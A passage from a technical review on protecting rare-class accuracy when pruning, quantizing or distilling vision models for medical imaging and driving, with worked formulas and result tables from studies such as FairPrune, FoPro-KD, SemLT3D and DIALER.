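A large accuracy gap between common and rare classes remains even after logit adjustment. In *BAPE* (2025), a network with logit adjustment, trained for 200 epochs on long-tailed CIFAR-100, correctly classified 67.2% of images from classes with many examples and 29.5% of those from classes with few. Doubling the training time raised these figures to 68.1% and 32.4%.

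### Class weights in a pruned detector

Cygert and Czyżewski tried repeat-factor sampling, two versions of the square-root weights and the effective-number weights on their detector. The square-root weights worked best when they could also fall below 1 for common classes. The table shows how much they changed AP in the unpruned detector and in the one with 70% of its filters removed.

| Class | Cityscapes, unpruned | Cityscapes, pruned | BDD100K, unpruned | BDD100K, pruned |
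|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| Person | 0 | −0.002 | −0.001 | +0.010 |
| Rider | +0.003 | −0.005 | +0.004 | +0.029 |
| Bicycle | +0.003 | 0 | +0.001 | +0.022 |
| Motorcycle | +0.007 | +0.012 | +0.014 | +0.029 |
| Truck | +0.018 | +0.023 | +0.004 | +0.028 |
| Bus | +0.017 | +0.046 | +0.011 | +0.030 |
| Train | +0.007 | +0.084 | +0.031 | 0 |
| Mean (mAP) | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.007 | +0.018 |

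The weights improved the pruned detector far more than the unpruned one, and performance on the common classes barely fell. On Cityscapes, the train class accounts for more than half of the gain in mAP. On BDD100K, however, the pruned detector still scored zero on trains, while the unpruned one rose from zero to 0.031.

Class weighting reduced the extra AP loss that pruning caused for rare classes but did not eliminate it. Without weights, pruning lowered AP for motorcycles by 0.048 more than for cars on BDD100K and by 0.017 more on Cityscapes. When both the pruned and unpruned detectors had class weights, these gaps fell to 0.038 and 0.009. The pruned detector with weights still had a motorcycle AP of 0.179 on BDD100K, about 18% below the 0.218 of the unpruned detector without weights.

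The benefit of the loss weights grew with the share of filters removed. On Cityscapes they added 0.008 to mAP at 30%, 0.010 at 50% and 0.019 at 70%, and about 0.02 in further runs at 75% and 80%. At 30% they restored the AP for trains to 0.222, the same as in the unpruned, unweighted detector. An engineer who removes few filters may therefore recover most of the rare-class performance by changing one line in the loss.

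The effect did not appear when Cygert and Czyżewski removed individual weights. With 95% of the weights removed, class weighting raised mAP by only 0.006, about as much as it did for the unpruned detector. They suggest that removing whole filters is the harder problem and that a network with scattered zeros can accommodate different classes more easily.

Another possible reason is that a large network often fits its rare training examples almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss near zero by a large weight changes little. A network short of capacity still makes errors on those examples, so weighting their loss has more effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that extra weight for small groups worked better in narrow networks than in wide ones, which fits this account. The result for the detector with 95% of its weights removed fits less well, since its overall mAP was about as low as that of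 the detector with 70% of its filters removed.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Cygert and Czyżewski also tried some of the weights at half and double strength and report the best setting, which slightly favours the method. That choice could partly explain a gain of 0.007, but almost certainly not the gain of 0.084 on trains. Their study is the only direct evidence here on driving data, and it covers one detector that started out large, so it provides little evidence about detectors designed to be small.

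### A penalty for unequal losses

Tran and colleagues start from their own theory, in which a class suffers more from pruning when its gradient is long and its loss curves sharply. Their full remedy forces both quantities to be equal across groups during training. It takes more than ten times as long to run as a simpler version that forces only the losses to be equal:

$$\min_\theta\ J(\theta; D) \quad \text{such that} \quad J(\theta; D_a) = J(\theta; D)\ \text{ for every group } a$$

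Here $J(\theta; D)$ is the average loss over all the data and $J(\theta; D_a)$ is the average over group $a$. The training software enforces the condition with penalties whose weights it adjusts during training. Suppose a common class with 98% of the images has a loss of 0.38 and a rare class with 2% has a loss of 1.40, for an average of 0.40. The rare class contributes only 0.028 to that average. A penalty of half the gap between its loss and the average adds 0.50, so lowering the rare class's loss now reduces the training objective much more.

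However, the network can also equalize the losses by getting worse on the common class. The table gives the results for Tran and colleagues' small face classifier, to which they applied the penalty after pruning. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the age groups.

| Weights removed | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Gap, no penalty | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
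| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points |

At 90% sparsity, the gap nearly closed, but overall accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The best group must have lost at least 3.7 points, since its accuracy was at least 55.9% before and at most 52.2% after. By the same reasoning, the worst group gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing. At 70% sparsity, the penalty lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

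The penalty worked better on larger networks. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, tested on faces, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, it narrowed the gaps while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary pruning. Applying it after pruning often worked better than applying it before, especially at high sparsity, which helps engineers who can't retrain the original model. The experiments compared only versions with and without the penalty and had no baseline with plain class weights, which would be a simpler way to get part of the same effect. None of the datasets contains medical or driving images.

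### Ranking weights without the effect of weight decay

Good and colleagues change which weights the engineer removes and need no information about classes. Their undecayed pruning begins from a conflict in common practice. Many networks train with weight decay, and methods that rank weights by their gradients then use a gradient that includes its pull. Undecayed pruning subtracts that pull and gives weight $i$ the score

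$$s_i = \left|-\theta_i\, g_i + \varepsilon\, \theta_i^2\right|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight, $g_i$ the gradient of the full training loss and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the decay. The weights with the lowest scores go first. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of zero scores 0.000125, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.003 scores 0.000305. Undecayed pruning removes the larger weight and keeps the smaller one, while magnitude pruning does the opposite.

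On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet with 98% of its weights removed reached 81.8% accuracy with undecayed pruning and 78.7% with magnitude pruning. The slope that measures how far weak classes fall behind was 1.55 with undecayed pruning and 1.79 with magnitude pruning. For a class that starts 10% below average, these figures imply a recall of about 69% and 65%, respectively. At 95% sparsity, the advantage of undecayed pruning was only about one point of accuracy and 0.08 on the slope. Undecayed pruning was at least as accurate as magnitude pruning in 17 of 20 combinations of network size and sparsity, so the weak classes did not gain at the others' expense.

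Good and colleagues call the improvement minor. Once training has converged, $g_i$ is zero and the score reduces to $\varepsilon\theta_i^2$, which ranks the weights exactly as magnitude pruning does. A weight that only a rare class uses, and that weight decay has therefore kept small, would be pruned early by either method. The study used balanced datasets, so it could not test this case.

### Pruning that uses group labels

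Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, prune a skin-disease classifier to make it more equal across patient groups. For each weight they estimate how much the loss of each group would rise without it, using the curvature of that group's loss, and they combine the two estimates:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_i^2\left(h_i^{0} - \beta\, h_i^{1}\right)$$

The method gives each weight $\theta_i$ the score $\frac{1}{2}\theta_i^2(h_i^0 - \beta h_i^1)$, where $h_i^0$ is the curvature for the group the model serves worse, $h_i^1$ is the curvature for the better-served group, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $h_i^1$ counts. It removes the lowest-scoring weights a few per cent at a time, without further training. With $\beta = 0.33$, a weight of 0.5 with curvatures of 0.2 and 0.9 scores −0.012, and one with curvatures of 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.017. The method removes the first weight earlier only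 because it is more useful to the better-served group.

Wu and colleagues tested a VGG-11 network on Fitzpatrick17k with 35% of the weights removed and on ISIC-2019 with 50% removed. In these data, the unpruned network did better on dark skin than on light skin. The table gives recall averaged over diseases. Ordinary curvature pruning uses the same kind of estimate, but for all patients together.

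| Patient group | Unpruned | Ordinary curvature pruning | FairPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, Fitzpatrick17k | 58.1% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Light skin, Fitzpatrick17k | 49.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| Women, ISIC-2019 | 73.3% | 73.4% | 67.4% |
| Men, ISIC-2019 | 68.4% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

The gaps narrowed from 8.6 points to 4.2 and from 4.9 to 0.1 because recall fell in both groups, but more in the better-served one. The worse-served group had higher recall under ordinary pruning on both datasets, so a clinic that cares about missed diagnoses has no reason to choose this version. *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) applies the idea to whole channels, which ordinary hardware can skip, but it also compares patient groups.

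Replacing the patient groups with common and rare diseases would be simple in principle, but the software would have to estimate the loss curvature for the rare class from a few dozen images. If the network has memorised those images, the curvature is close to zero for nearly every weight and is no guide to which ones matter.

LTAP (Long-Tailed Adaptive Pruner) addresses rare classes most directly. In *Balancing Model Efficiency and Performance*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) score each parameter on several criteria and adjust the balance among them during pruning to prioritize protecting the parameters most critical for rare classes. They report that LTAP outperformed existing pruning methods on several long-tailed datasets, which makes it a better match for the problem than the methods above, all of which come from balanced data or group comparisons. The paper's lay summary suggests using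 LTAP to spot unusual hazards for self-driving cars. A useful test for that purpose would compare it with ordinary pruning followed by class-weighted training, at the same speed on the same device, because Cygert and Czyżewski's results show how much class weights can do alone.

### Using pruning to find weak examples

*Attend Who Is Weak* (Jaiswal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses pruning during training to identify images that are hard for the network to learn, then gives those images extra attention. The method follows from the disagreements that Hooker and colleagues found between pruned and unpruned networks. If removing small weights changes a prediction, that prediction was probably unreliable to begin with. The method improved results by 2 to 3% on locating skin lesions in photographs, in several training settings with full or partial labels.

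Unlike class weighting, the method doesn't require knowing which images are rare. It can pick out an odd example inside a common class, such as a lesion of unusual size or one close in colour to the surrounding skin, and Jaiswal and colleagues argue that imbalances within classes exist even in carefully balanced data. But it can also pick out mislabelled images, and extra attention to those would do harm. Radiologists in Holste and colleagues' study disputed many chest X-ray labels. The Waymo study of rare vehicles is another reason for caution, because labelling more hard objects helped its detector no more than labelling random ones.

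*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) uses pruning in a related way. In contrastive learning, a network learns features without class labels by matching altered copies of the same image. According to the paper's analysis, fewer neurons specialise in the features of rare classes when the data are imbalanced. To counter this, the method leaves out small weights when computing the network's output but keeps all weights trainable. This raised accuracy on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with larger gains when the imbalance was greater, and generally narrowed the gap between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth. Because every weight stays in the network, the method doesn't reduce memory use or computation on the device.

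### Quantization for long-tailed data

Studies of quantization that protects rare classes are few and recent. In *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*, Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026) show that a 4-bit network trained on ten classes of very unequal size was much more confident on the largest classes than on the smallest. The accuracy lost to quantization also varied widely from class to class.

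Their base method changes how the network rounds. It assumes that the weights in a layer roughly follow a bell curve, replaces each weight by its rank on that curve and then rounds the rank:

$$z = \alpha\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right), \qquad w_q = \frac{\text{round}(2^{m-1} z)}{2^{m-1}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the layer's mean and standard deviation, $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, $m$ is the number of bits and $\alpha$ sets the range. At 4 bits and $\alpha = 1$, the steps are 0.125 wide. A weight a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.08 and rounds to 0.125. If the same number of steps covered three standard deviations on each side of the mean, that weight would round to zero. Many weights lie close to the mean, so ranking them first uses the available values more evenly. Ranking also distorts the weights, so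 the network has to train with the rounding in place.

For long-tailed data, Chen and colleagues add three corrections:

1. They rescale the features of each class by that class's own spread, because small classes have very different spreads from large ones.
2. They raise the loss weight of small classes. A statistical test for equal variances sets the class size below which the extra weight applies.
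3. They adjust the final scores to stop overconfident common classes from overriding rare ones.

The last two are versions of class weighting and logit adjustment, designed for a network that trains at low precision. Chen and colleagues report gains over existing methods on long-tailed CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of digits, but they did not test medical or driving images. For those, most engineers would start with 8 bits. Quantization often does little harm at that precision, and simply including rare classes among the calibration images may be enough.

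### Variety that 88 images do not contain

All these methods reuse the images an engineer already has. If one pneumomediastinum patient in a hundred looks unusual on X-ray, perhaps because of earlier surgery, the chance that none of 88 training images shows this appearance is 0.99 to the power of 88, or 41%. No weighting can teach the network an appearance that is missing from its training images. Giving the 88 images more weight may make things worse by pushing the network to memorise details of those patients. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attributed their largest networks' loss of accuracy on rare classes to such overfitting.

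New examples of rare classes improved the full-size driving detectors of Jiang and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues. Neither group tested whether a small network gains as much. It might gain less because it has less capacity to learn new features. Researchers could test this directly by training a large and a small network with 88, 200 and 500 images of one disease and measuring whether the performance gap between them widens or narrows.

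Altering copies of existing images is cheaper than collecting new ones. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) describes augmentation methods designed for scarce classes. Rotating an X-ray or pasting a motorcycle into a new street adds variety in position and background, but the disease or the motorcycle looks the same. Synthetic images from a generator have a similar limit. A generator trained on NIH-CXR-LT could learn ordinary anatomy from the other 78,418 X-rays, but it would have only the same 88 examples of pneumomediastinum.

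For compressed networks, the closest evidence is Cygert and Czyżewski's experiment with altered training images. On night images, this training raised mAP by 0.041 for the detector with 70% of its filters removed and by 0.027 for the unpruned one, so a heavily pruned network can still learn from more varied images. Every class received the same alterations, so the experiment did not test whether a pruned network would gain as much from extra images of a rare class.

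## Using larger models to help small ones

Unlike class weights and pruning rules, a larger model can add knowledge from outside the engineer's existing images and network. Engineers can use it to train the small model before deployment, which doesn't increase the time or memory the small model needs to run. They can also use it on the device to recheck the small model's uncertain predictions, but this takes extra time and memory. The benefit for rare classes depends mostly on the larger model's training data, because a large model trained on the same long-tailed images tends to do badly on the same rare classes.

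### The distillation loss

Distillation trains the student on the correct labels and the teacher's outputs together. For one image with correct class $y$, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln s_y) + \alpha \sum_k t_k\,(-\ln s_k), \qquad t_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the probability the student assigns to class $k$, and $z_k$ is the teacher's raw score for that class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the label. The second averages the same loss over all classes, weighted by the teacher's probabilities $t_k$. The mixing weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the teacher influences the loss.

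The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities spread over the classes. Suppose a teacher scores a photograph of a motorcycle 6 for motorcycle, 4 for bicycle and 1 for car. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 1%. At $T = 4$ they are 53%, 32% and 15%, so the student gets a stronger signal that motorcycles resemble bicycles.

Using the two terms together is equivalent to training on a single blended label. Each class gets $\alpha t_k$, and the correct class gets an additional $1 - \alpha$. If the teacher mistakes the motorcycle for a bicycle, giving 80% to bicycle and 15% to motorcycle, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the blended label is 58% motorcycle and 40% bicycle, which still favours the right answer. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it is 24% motorcycle and 72% bicycle, so the student learns the mistake.

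### How a teacher passes on its bias

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) tested whether distillation helps every class. On ImageNet, where the classes are about the same size, a ResNet-34 teacher raised a ResNet-18 student's average accuracy by 0.15 points but lowered accuracy on its ten worst classes by 3.6 points. With a ResNet-50 teacher, average accuracy fell by 0.09 points and accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 1.0 point.

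They then made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. Teacher and student were both 56-layer ResNets, so these results show the effect of imitation without compression.

| Training | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, ten worst classes | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.2% | 2.3% | 76.0% | 60.3% |
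| Ordinary distillation | 45.4% | 0.9% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Distillation with a separate weight for each class | 48.6% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 64.7% |

On CIFAR-100, distillation raised average accuracy by two points, but the number of correct answers on the ten worst classes fell from about 23 to 9 out of 1,000 test images. The worst classes are not always the rarest, although the two groups overlap heavily in such data. On CIFAR-10, distillation improved accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. The rarest class there still has 50 training images, compared with five in CIFAR-100, and only nine other classes to be confused with. Distillation therefore does not always harm rare classes, and seems to do so only when the teacher has failed to learn them.

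To see where the harm came from, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and measured the teacher's margin on test images. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. The average margin was negative in five groups, so the teacher was often confident and wrong, and the student mostly reproduced these errors.

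Engineers have to check a teacher for bias against rare classes on images held out of training, because a large network usually gets its own training images right. Such bias may be one reason why Karjol and Hanna's distilled driving detector was no better than an ordinary detector at finding rare road users, since its teacher had trained on the same long-tailed data.

### Correcting the teacher

The remedy in the last row of the table gives each class its own mixing weight:

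$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\ \text{average over images of class } y \text{ of}\ \left[t_y - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k \neq y} t_k\right]\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With 100 classes, this is almost the same as the teacher's average probability for the correct class. If the teacher averages 60% on car photographs, the weight is 0.60 and the student learns from a mixture. If it averages 3% on strollers, the weight is 0.02 and the student learns almost entirely from the labels.

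The weights are hard to estimate for rare classes, where they matter most. Lukasik and colleagues set aside up to 20 images per class to estimate them, but never more than half of a class's images, so the rarest class in CIFAR-100 had only two or three. On the long-tailed version of ImageNet, the method did not help the 100 worst classes, which scored 1.1% with either kind of distillation and 1.4% with labels alone.

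Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, splits the teacher's influence on the student into two parts. The first is how much probability the teacher gives to each group of classes (common, medium and rare), and the second is how it divides that probability within each group. On a batch from the balanced version of CIFAR-100, a teacher gave the three groups 35%, 32% and 32% of its total probability. On the long-tailed version, the shares were 44%, 30% and 26%.

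Kim multiplies each group's probability by a factor that would make the batch totals equal. In this example, the factors are 0.77 for the common group, 1.11 for the medium group and 1.27 for the rare group. Kim then rescales the probabilities for each image so that they add up to 100%. Teacher probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% for an image become 39%, 22% and 39%.

The part of distillation that teaches differences within a group also needs a correction. Ordinary distillation weights this part by the probability the teacher gives the group, so if the teacher gives all the rare classes together 2%, the student learns almost nothing from that image about how one rare class differs from another. Kim gives all three groups the same weight. On long-tailed versions of three photo datasets, this improved on earlier methods both overall and on the rare classes, and the student outperformed its teacher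 in nearly every case.

*Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes several other methods with the same aim. Some reweight the distillation term by class, some train several teachers on less imbalanced subsets and combine them, and one, DiVE, flattens the teacher's predictions before the student learns from them. Kim points out that earlier methods for long-tailed data generally gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so their results provide little evidence about small models.

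### Matching the original model's scores

When an engineer prunes a trained network, the unpruned version is a ready-made teacher. Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, used it to reduce the number of images on which the two versions disagree. Their loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + \beta L_{\text{scores}} + \gamma L_{\text{prediction}}$$

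$L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct labels. $L_{\text{scores}}$ is the squared difference between the raw scores of the compressed and original networks. $L_{\text{prediction}}$ treats the class the original network predicted as the label. The experiments covered every combination of the three losses and several ways of setting their weights.

The largest reduction in disagreements, 4.1 times, came from a lightly pruned 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, trained with the score-matching term alone.

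| ResNet-20, 10,000 test images | Existing method | Score matching |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the original scored 68.8%) | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Disagreements with the original | 1,903 | 465 |
| Disagreements where the original was right | 639 | 113 |

Pruning with the existing method made 9.3% of the original network's correct answers wrong, compared with 1.6% with score matching. The existing method already included a form of distillation, which made it a strong baseline.

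Gains were smaller elsewhere. Disagreements fell by a factor of 2.4 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In brain scans, where the task was to outline abnormal tissue, the number of pixels the networks disagreed on fell by a factor of 1.7. On one CIFAR-10 network, score matching alone raised disagreements from 472 to 576. Adding the ordinary label loss was safer, matching or beating the existing method on all 12 networks.

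Pruning had hurt some classes more than others, such as cats in CIFAR-10, and the training losses that included score matching largely prevented this. But the photo datasets were balanced, so the experiment did not test rare classes. A compressed model that matches the original also repeats its mistakes. The uncompressed chest X-ray network of Pham, Nguyen and colleagues missed most rare findings, and a compressed version that agreed with it perfectly would miss the same ones.

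### A teacher from outside medicine

A teacher trained on different data avoids the long tail. In *FoPro-KD*, Elbatel, Martí and Li (2023) trained a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 teacher that had learned general visual features from ImageNet photographs without labels and was never trained on medical images.

The method handles a mismatch between the teacher's photographs and the medical images by altering the images. Any picture can be split into waves of different frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shading and high ones carry fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Training then alternates between two stages:

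1. A small generator learns a pattern of amplitudes. Mixing this pattern into a medical image, while leaving the phases alone, should produce activity inside the teacher that resembles its activity on ordinary photographs.
2. The student trains on the original medical images with a loss that corrects for class frequency. A second loss pulls its features towards the teacher's features for the altered versions.

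After the student trains for five passes, the generator trains for one, in which it also learns to find patterns on which the student and teacher still differ. Only the small ResNet-18 is needed in the clinic.

Elbatel and colleagues tested it on HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 images of the digestive tract in 23 classes. The rare classes have fewer than 70 images each and include Barrett's oesophagus, which can turn into cancer. Balanced softmax, listed in the table, builds class frequencies into the training loss, much as logit adjustment does.

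| Training of the ResNet-18 | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 74.7% | 4.1% |
| Balanced distillation from a teacher trained on the same images | 92.5% | 69.9% | 17.4% |
| Balanced softmax, no teacher | 91.4% | 66.0% | 26.5% |
| FoPro-KD | 92.8% | 68.1% | 31.9% |

Most of the rise on rare classes came from the balanced loss. The teacher added 5.4 points, less than the variation between the five test splits (about 8 points either way), which is large because each split has at most 14 test images of any rare class. The medium classes scored 6.6 points lower than with ordinary training.

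Results on skin lesions are more reliable because every experiment was repeated on five random splits. When the most common lesion had 500 times as many training images as the rarest, average accuracy across equally sized test classes was 50.2% with ordinary training, 59.0% with balanced softmax and 61.9% with FoPro-KD. At imbalances of 1,000 and 2,000 to one, balanced softmax was 2.7 and 1.9 points more accurate than the method whose teacher had trained on the same lesions, as expected from teacher bias.

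The size of the teacher hardly mattered. A student that started from ImageNet weights classified 52.1% of the rarest lesions correctly without a teacher, and 55.9% with either a frozen ResNet-50 or a frozen ResNet-18, which is no bigger than the student. The teacher apparently helped because its features stayed fixed, while the student's drifted towards the common lesions. Elbatel and colleagues say that X-rays and MRI scans, which look much less like photographs, need further work.

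### Language as a teacher for driving detectors

*SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge from CLIP to detectors that locate objects in 3D from cameras alone. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can measure how well a picture matches a phrase such as "police officer".

The detector represents each possible object as a list of numbers called a query. SemLT3D compares each query with CLIP's representations of the class names. It then uses the similarities to choose two of four small sub-networks, known as experts, to process the query. Related classes, such as adults and police officers, therefore tend to share experts. A fifth expert processes every query.

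During training, the software also projects each labelled 3D box onto the camera images, crops out the object and passes the crop to CLIP. CLIP computes the similarity between the crop and each class name, and the detector learns to reproduce these teacher scores from its own query. This step needs labelled boxes, so it does not run in the car.

On nuScenes with all 18 classes, the detector's mAP rose from 27.0 to 29.6 (out of 100), but common classes paid for part of the gain:

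| Version of the detector | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| Experts chosen without class names | 51.5 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| CLIP distillation only | 49.6 | 32.1 | 5.8 |
| Complete SemLT3D | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |

Nearly all the improvement on rare classes came from distillation. Dividing the work among experts without the class names eliminated almost all performance on those classes, presumably because each expert then had even fewer rare examples to learn from.

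The final detector uses a ResNet-50 to process images, so it is not a small model, and the additions slow it from 32.4 to 29.4 frames per second. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a large pretrained vision transformer raised the score on rare classes to 20.8, a far bigger gain than SemLT3D produced. The ResNet-50 version's rare-class AP of 6.0 is still too low to rely on, and it is unknown whether the same training would help a detector the size of YOLOv8-S.

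### Correcting a frozen small model as it runs

In *DIALER*, Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3-S, a model with 21 million parameters that was distilled from one with 7 billion. They kept its weights frozen and used it to classify road users cropped from images in four driving datasets, including Cityscapes and BDD100K.

The frozen model was up to 16 points more accurate than four systems that keep a ResNet-18 up to date by repeatedly retraining it on new video labeled by a much larger model. It used between 6% and 47% of the processor's time, while the retraining systems used nearly all of it. The frozen model's accuracy averaged 88.8% but varied greatly by class.

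| Class | Accuracy | A frequent wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.4% | Truck, 0.5% |
| Person | 95.5% | |
| Bus | 73.1% | Car, 23.8% |
| Motorcycle | 67.2% | Person, 12.6% |
| Bicycle | 66.8% | Motorcycle, 14.8% |
| Truck | 53.8% | Car, 41.0% |

Cars and people make up most of the objects in every dataset, and each of the other classes makes up less than 10%. The errors run mostly one way, since 41% of trucks become cars and almost no cars become trucks. DIALER exploits this pattern. Before deployment, it does the following with labelled images from public datasets:

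1. Group the images by their features, so that similar-looking vehicles fall in the same group.
2. Find the frequent confusions within each group, such as trucks labelled as cars.
3. Train a small adapter for each one, which adds a correction to the frozen model's features and sends the result through the same classifier.
4. Train two further models for each confusion, which look at the image again and take more time.

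On the road, the software considers correcting a prediction only when the frozen model predicts a common class with low confidence. It then finds the image's group and applies that group's adapters. If time remains, it also runs the slower models.

The adapter raised accuracy on trucks from 53.8% to 71.5%. The slower models added only 0.7 and 0.3 points, bringing it to 72.5%. Accuracy fell by just 0.8 points for cars and 0.4 for people, but these classes are much more common. In a stream of 1,000 objects with 650 cars and 40 trucks, the system would get about seven more trucks right and five more cars wrong. This is still worthwhile if mistaking a truck for a car is the more dangerous error.

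With DINOv3-S, accuracy on the rare classes rose by 14.0 percentage points, from 61.0%, across the four datasets together. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "up to 14.0%", but the conclusion correctly omits "up to", since the gains on individual datasets ranged from 9.5 to 15.5 points. Two other frozen models, each with 86 million parameters, gained 16.9 and 18.7 points. Both had started lower, at 46.8% and 53.6%, although they are four times the size of DINOv3-S.

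Simpler corrections gained less. A single small network shared by all the confusions gained 6.0 points, and two methods that compare an image's features with those of labelled examples gained 3.4 and 4.5.

DIALER also works on a small device. On a Jetson Orin NX, accuracy on the rare classes was 74.2% with one video stream of 30 objects per second and 72.6% with two. The software dropped the slower models first and kept most of the adapter's work. With three streams, the frozen model alone missed its deadline in 76% of cases, leaving no time for corrections.

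That deadline was one second for each batch of objects, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels 27 metres. A one-second delay is more acceptable for a roadside camera that counts traffic than for a system that controls the brakes. The main tests also used objects whose locations people had already marked. When Ryu and colleagues attached DIALER to a complete detector, average precision on the four rare classes rose from 42.4 to 49.2, about half the gain seen in classification. DIALER can change the label on a box the detector has drawn, but it cannot add a box for an object the detector missed.

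### Large pretrained models inside the detector

*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts two large pretrained models into the detector instead of teaching a small model. OWLv2, which learned from more than 10 billion image-text pairs, finds objects that match a phrase such as "a child" or "a wheelchair". Metric3Dv2 estimates the distance to every pixel in a photograph.

One branch of the detector proposes objects from lidar. The other takes OWLv2's boxes from the camera images, places them in 3D using the estimated distances, and corrects their positions with the lidar data. A final stage refines the proposals from both branches using further information from the lidar and OWLv2's features.

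On nuScenes, FOMO-3D reached an mAP of 27.6 on rare classes, compared with 20.0 for the best earlier method that Yang and colleagues tested. AP for children rose from 8.8 to 29.8, and common classes gained 2.0 points. The earlier method was a previous version of the late-fusion system of Ma and colleagues, whose current version scores slightly higher than FOMO-3D on both rare classes and children. Outside knowledge still clearly helped FOMO-3D on rare classes. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, the score on rare classes fell to 12.2, while the score on common classes stayed level.

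FOMO-3D needs too much computation to run in real time. It uses the largest version of each model, and OWLv2 runs 12 times for every moment of driving because it processes each image from the six cameras on a nuScenes car in two halves. Estimating distances adds more computation. Yang and colleagues recommend the detector for labelling recorded data, and suggest distilling such models into smaller ones for use on the road. Labelling may be more practical for small detectors, since Jiang and colleagues found that extra labels for rare vehicles helped far more than extra labels for ordinary ones.

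Large models also perform poorly on some classes. OWLv2 falsely detected debris and barriers so often that Yang and colleagues stopped using it for either class, and it can confuse trucks with trailers because internet captions use similar words for both.

### Handing over uncertain cases

Running the large model only on difficult images reduces computation. The device keeps the small model's prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the image to a larger model or a person. If the small model takes 5 milliseconds, the large one takes 100, and the device sends 10% of images to the large model, the average time is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 milliseconds. Each image sent to the large model still takes 105 milliseconds, which is too long for an immediate reaction in a car.

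Medicine usually allows more time than driving. A clinic that takes 100 X-rays a day, at 20 megabytes each, would have to upload 2 gigabytes to have them all read elsewhere. Sending only the ten that the small model is least certain about would take 200 megabytes, and a radiologist there could read them in about a tenth of the time.

Whether this helps rare classes depends on where their errors fall. Let $c$ be the share of a class's images that the small model gets right and keeps, $h$ the share it hands over, and $q$ the share of those that the larger model or the person gets right. The recall of the whole system is

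$$R = c + h\,q$$

Suppose that, of 100 trucks, the small model labels 45 correctly, passes 25 to the larger model and confidently labels the other 30 as cars. If the larger model gets 80% of its 25 trucks right, truck recall is (45 + 20) / 100 = 65%. Even a perfect larger model could not raise recall above 70%, because it never receives the 30 trucks labeled as cars.

Long-tailed training makes this failure more likely. In the earlier example of logit adjustment, the unadjusted network was 95% sure of the common disease, although the evidence in the image favoured the rare one. A rule that hands over only cases below 90% confidence would not hand over this one. Adjusting the scores for class frequency before comparing them with the threshold would send such images to a doctor, along with many more ordinary ones. A very small network can also fail this way when it is well calibrated overall,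 because it can still be overconfident on one class.

DIALER's results give a rough measure of the problem in driving, because it re-examines only low-confidence predictions. With enough time to run every stage, it lowered the share of mislabelled trucks from 46.2% to 27.5%, a reduction of about 40%. The remaining errors include trucks that the frozen model classified as cars with high confidence and trucks that the correction models also got wrong. Counting the two separately would show how much a larger second model could help. Selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low, can also widen accuracy gaps between groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2021.

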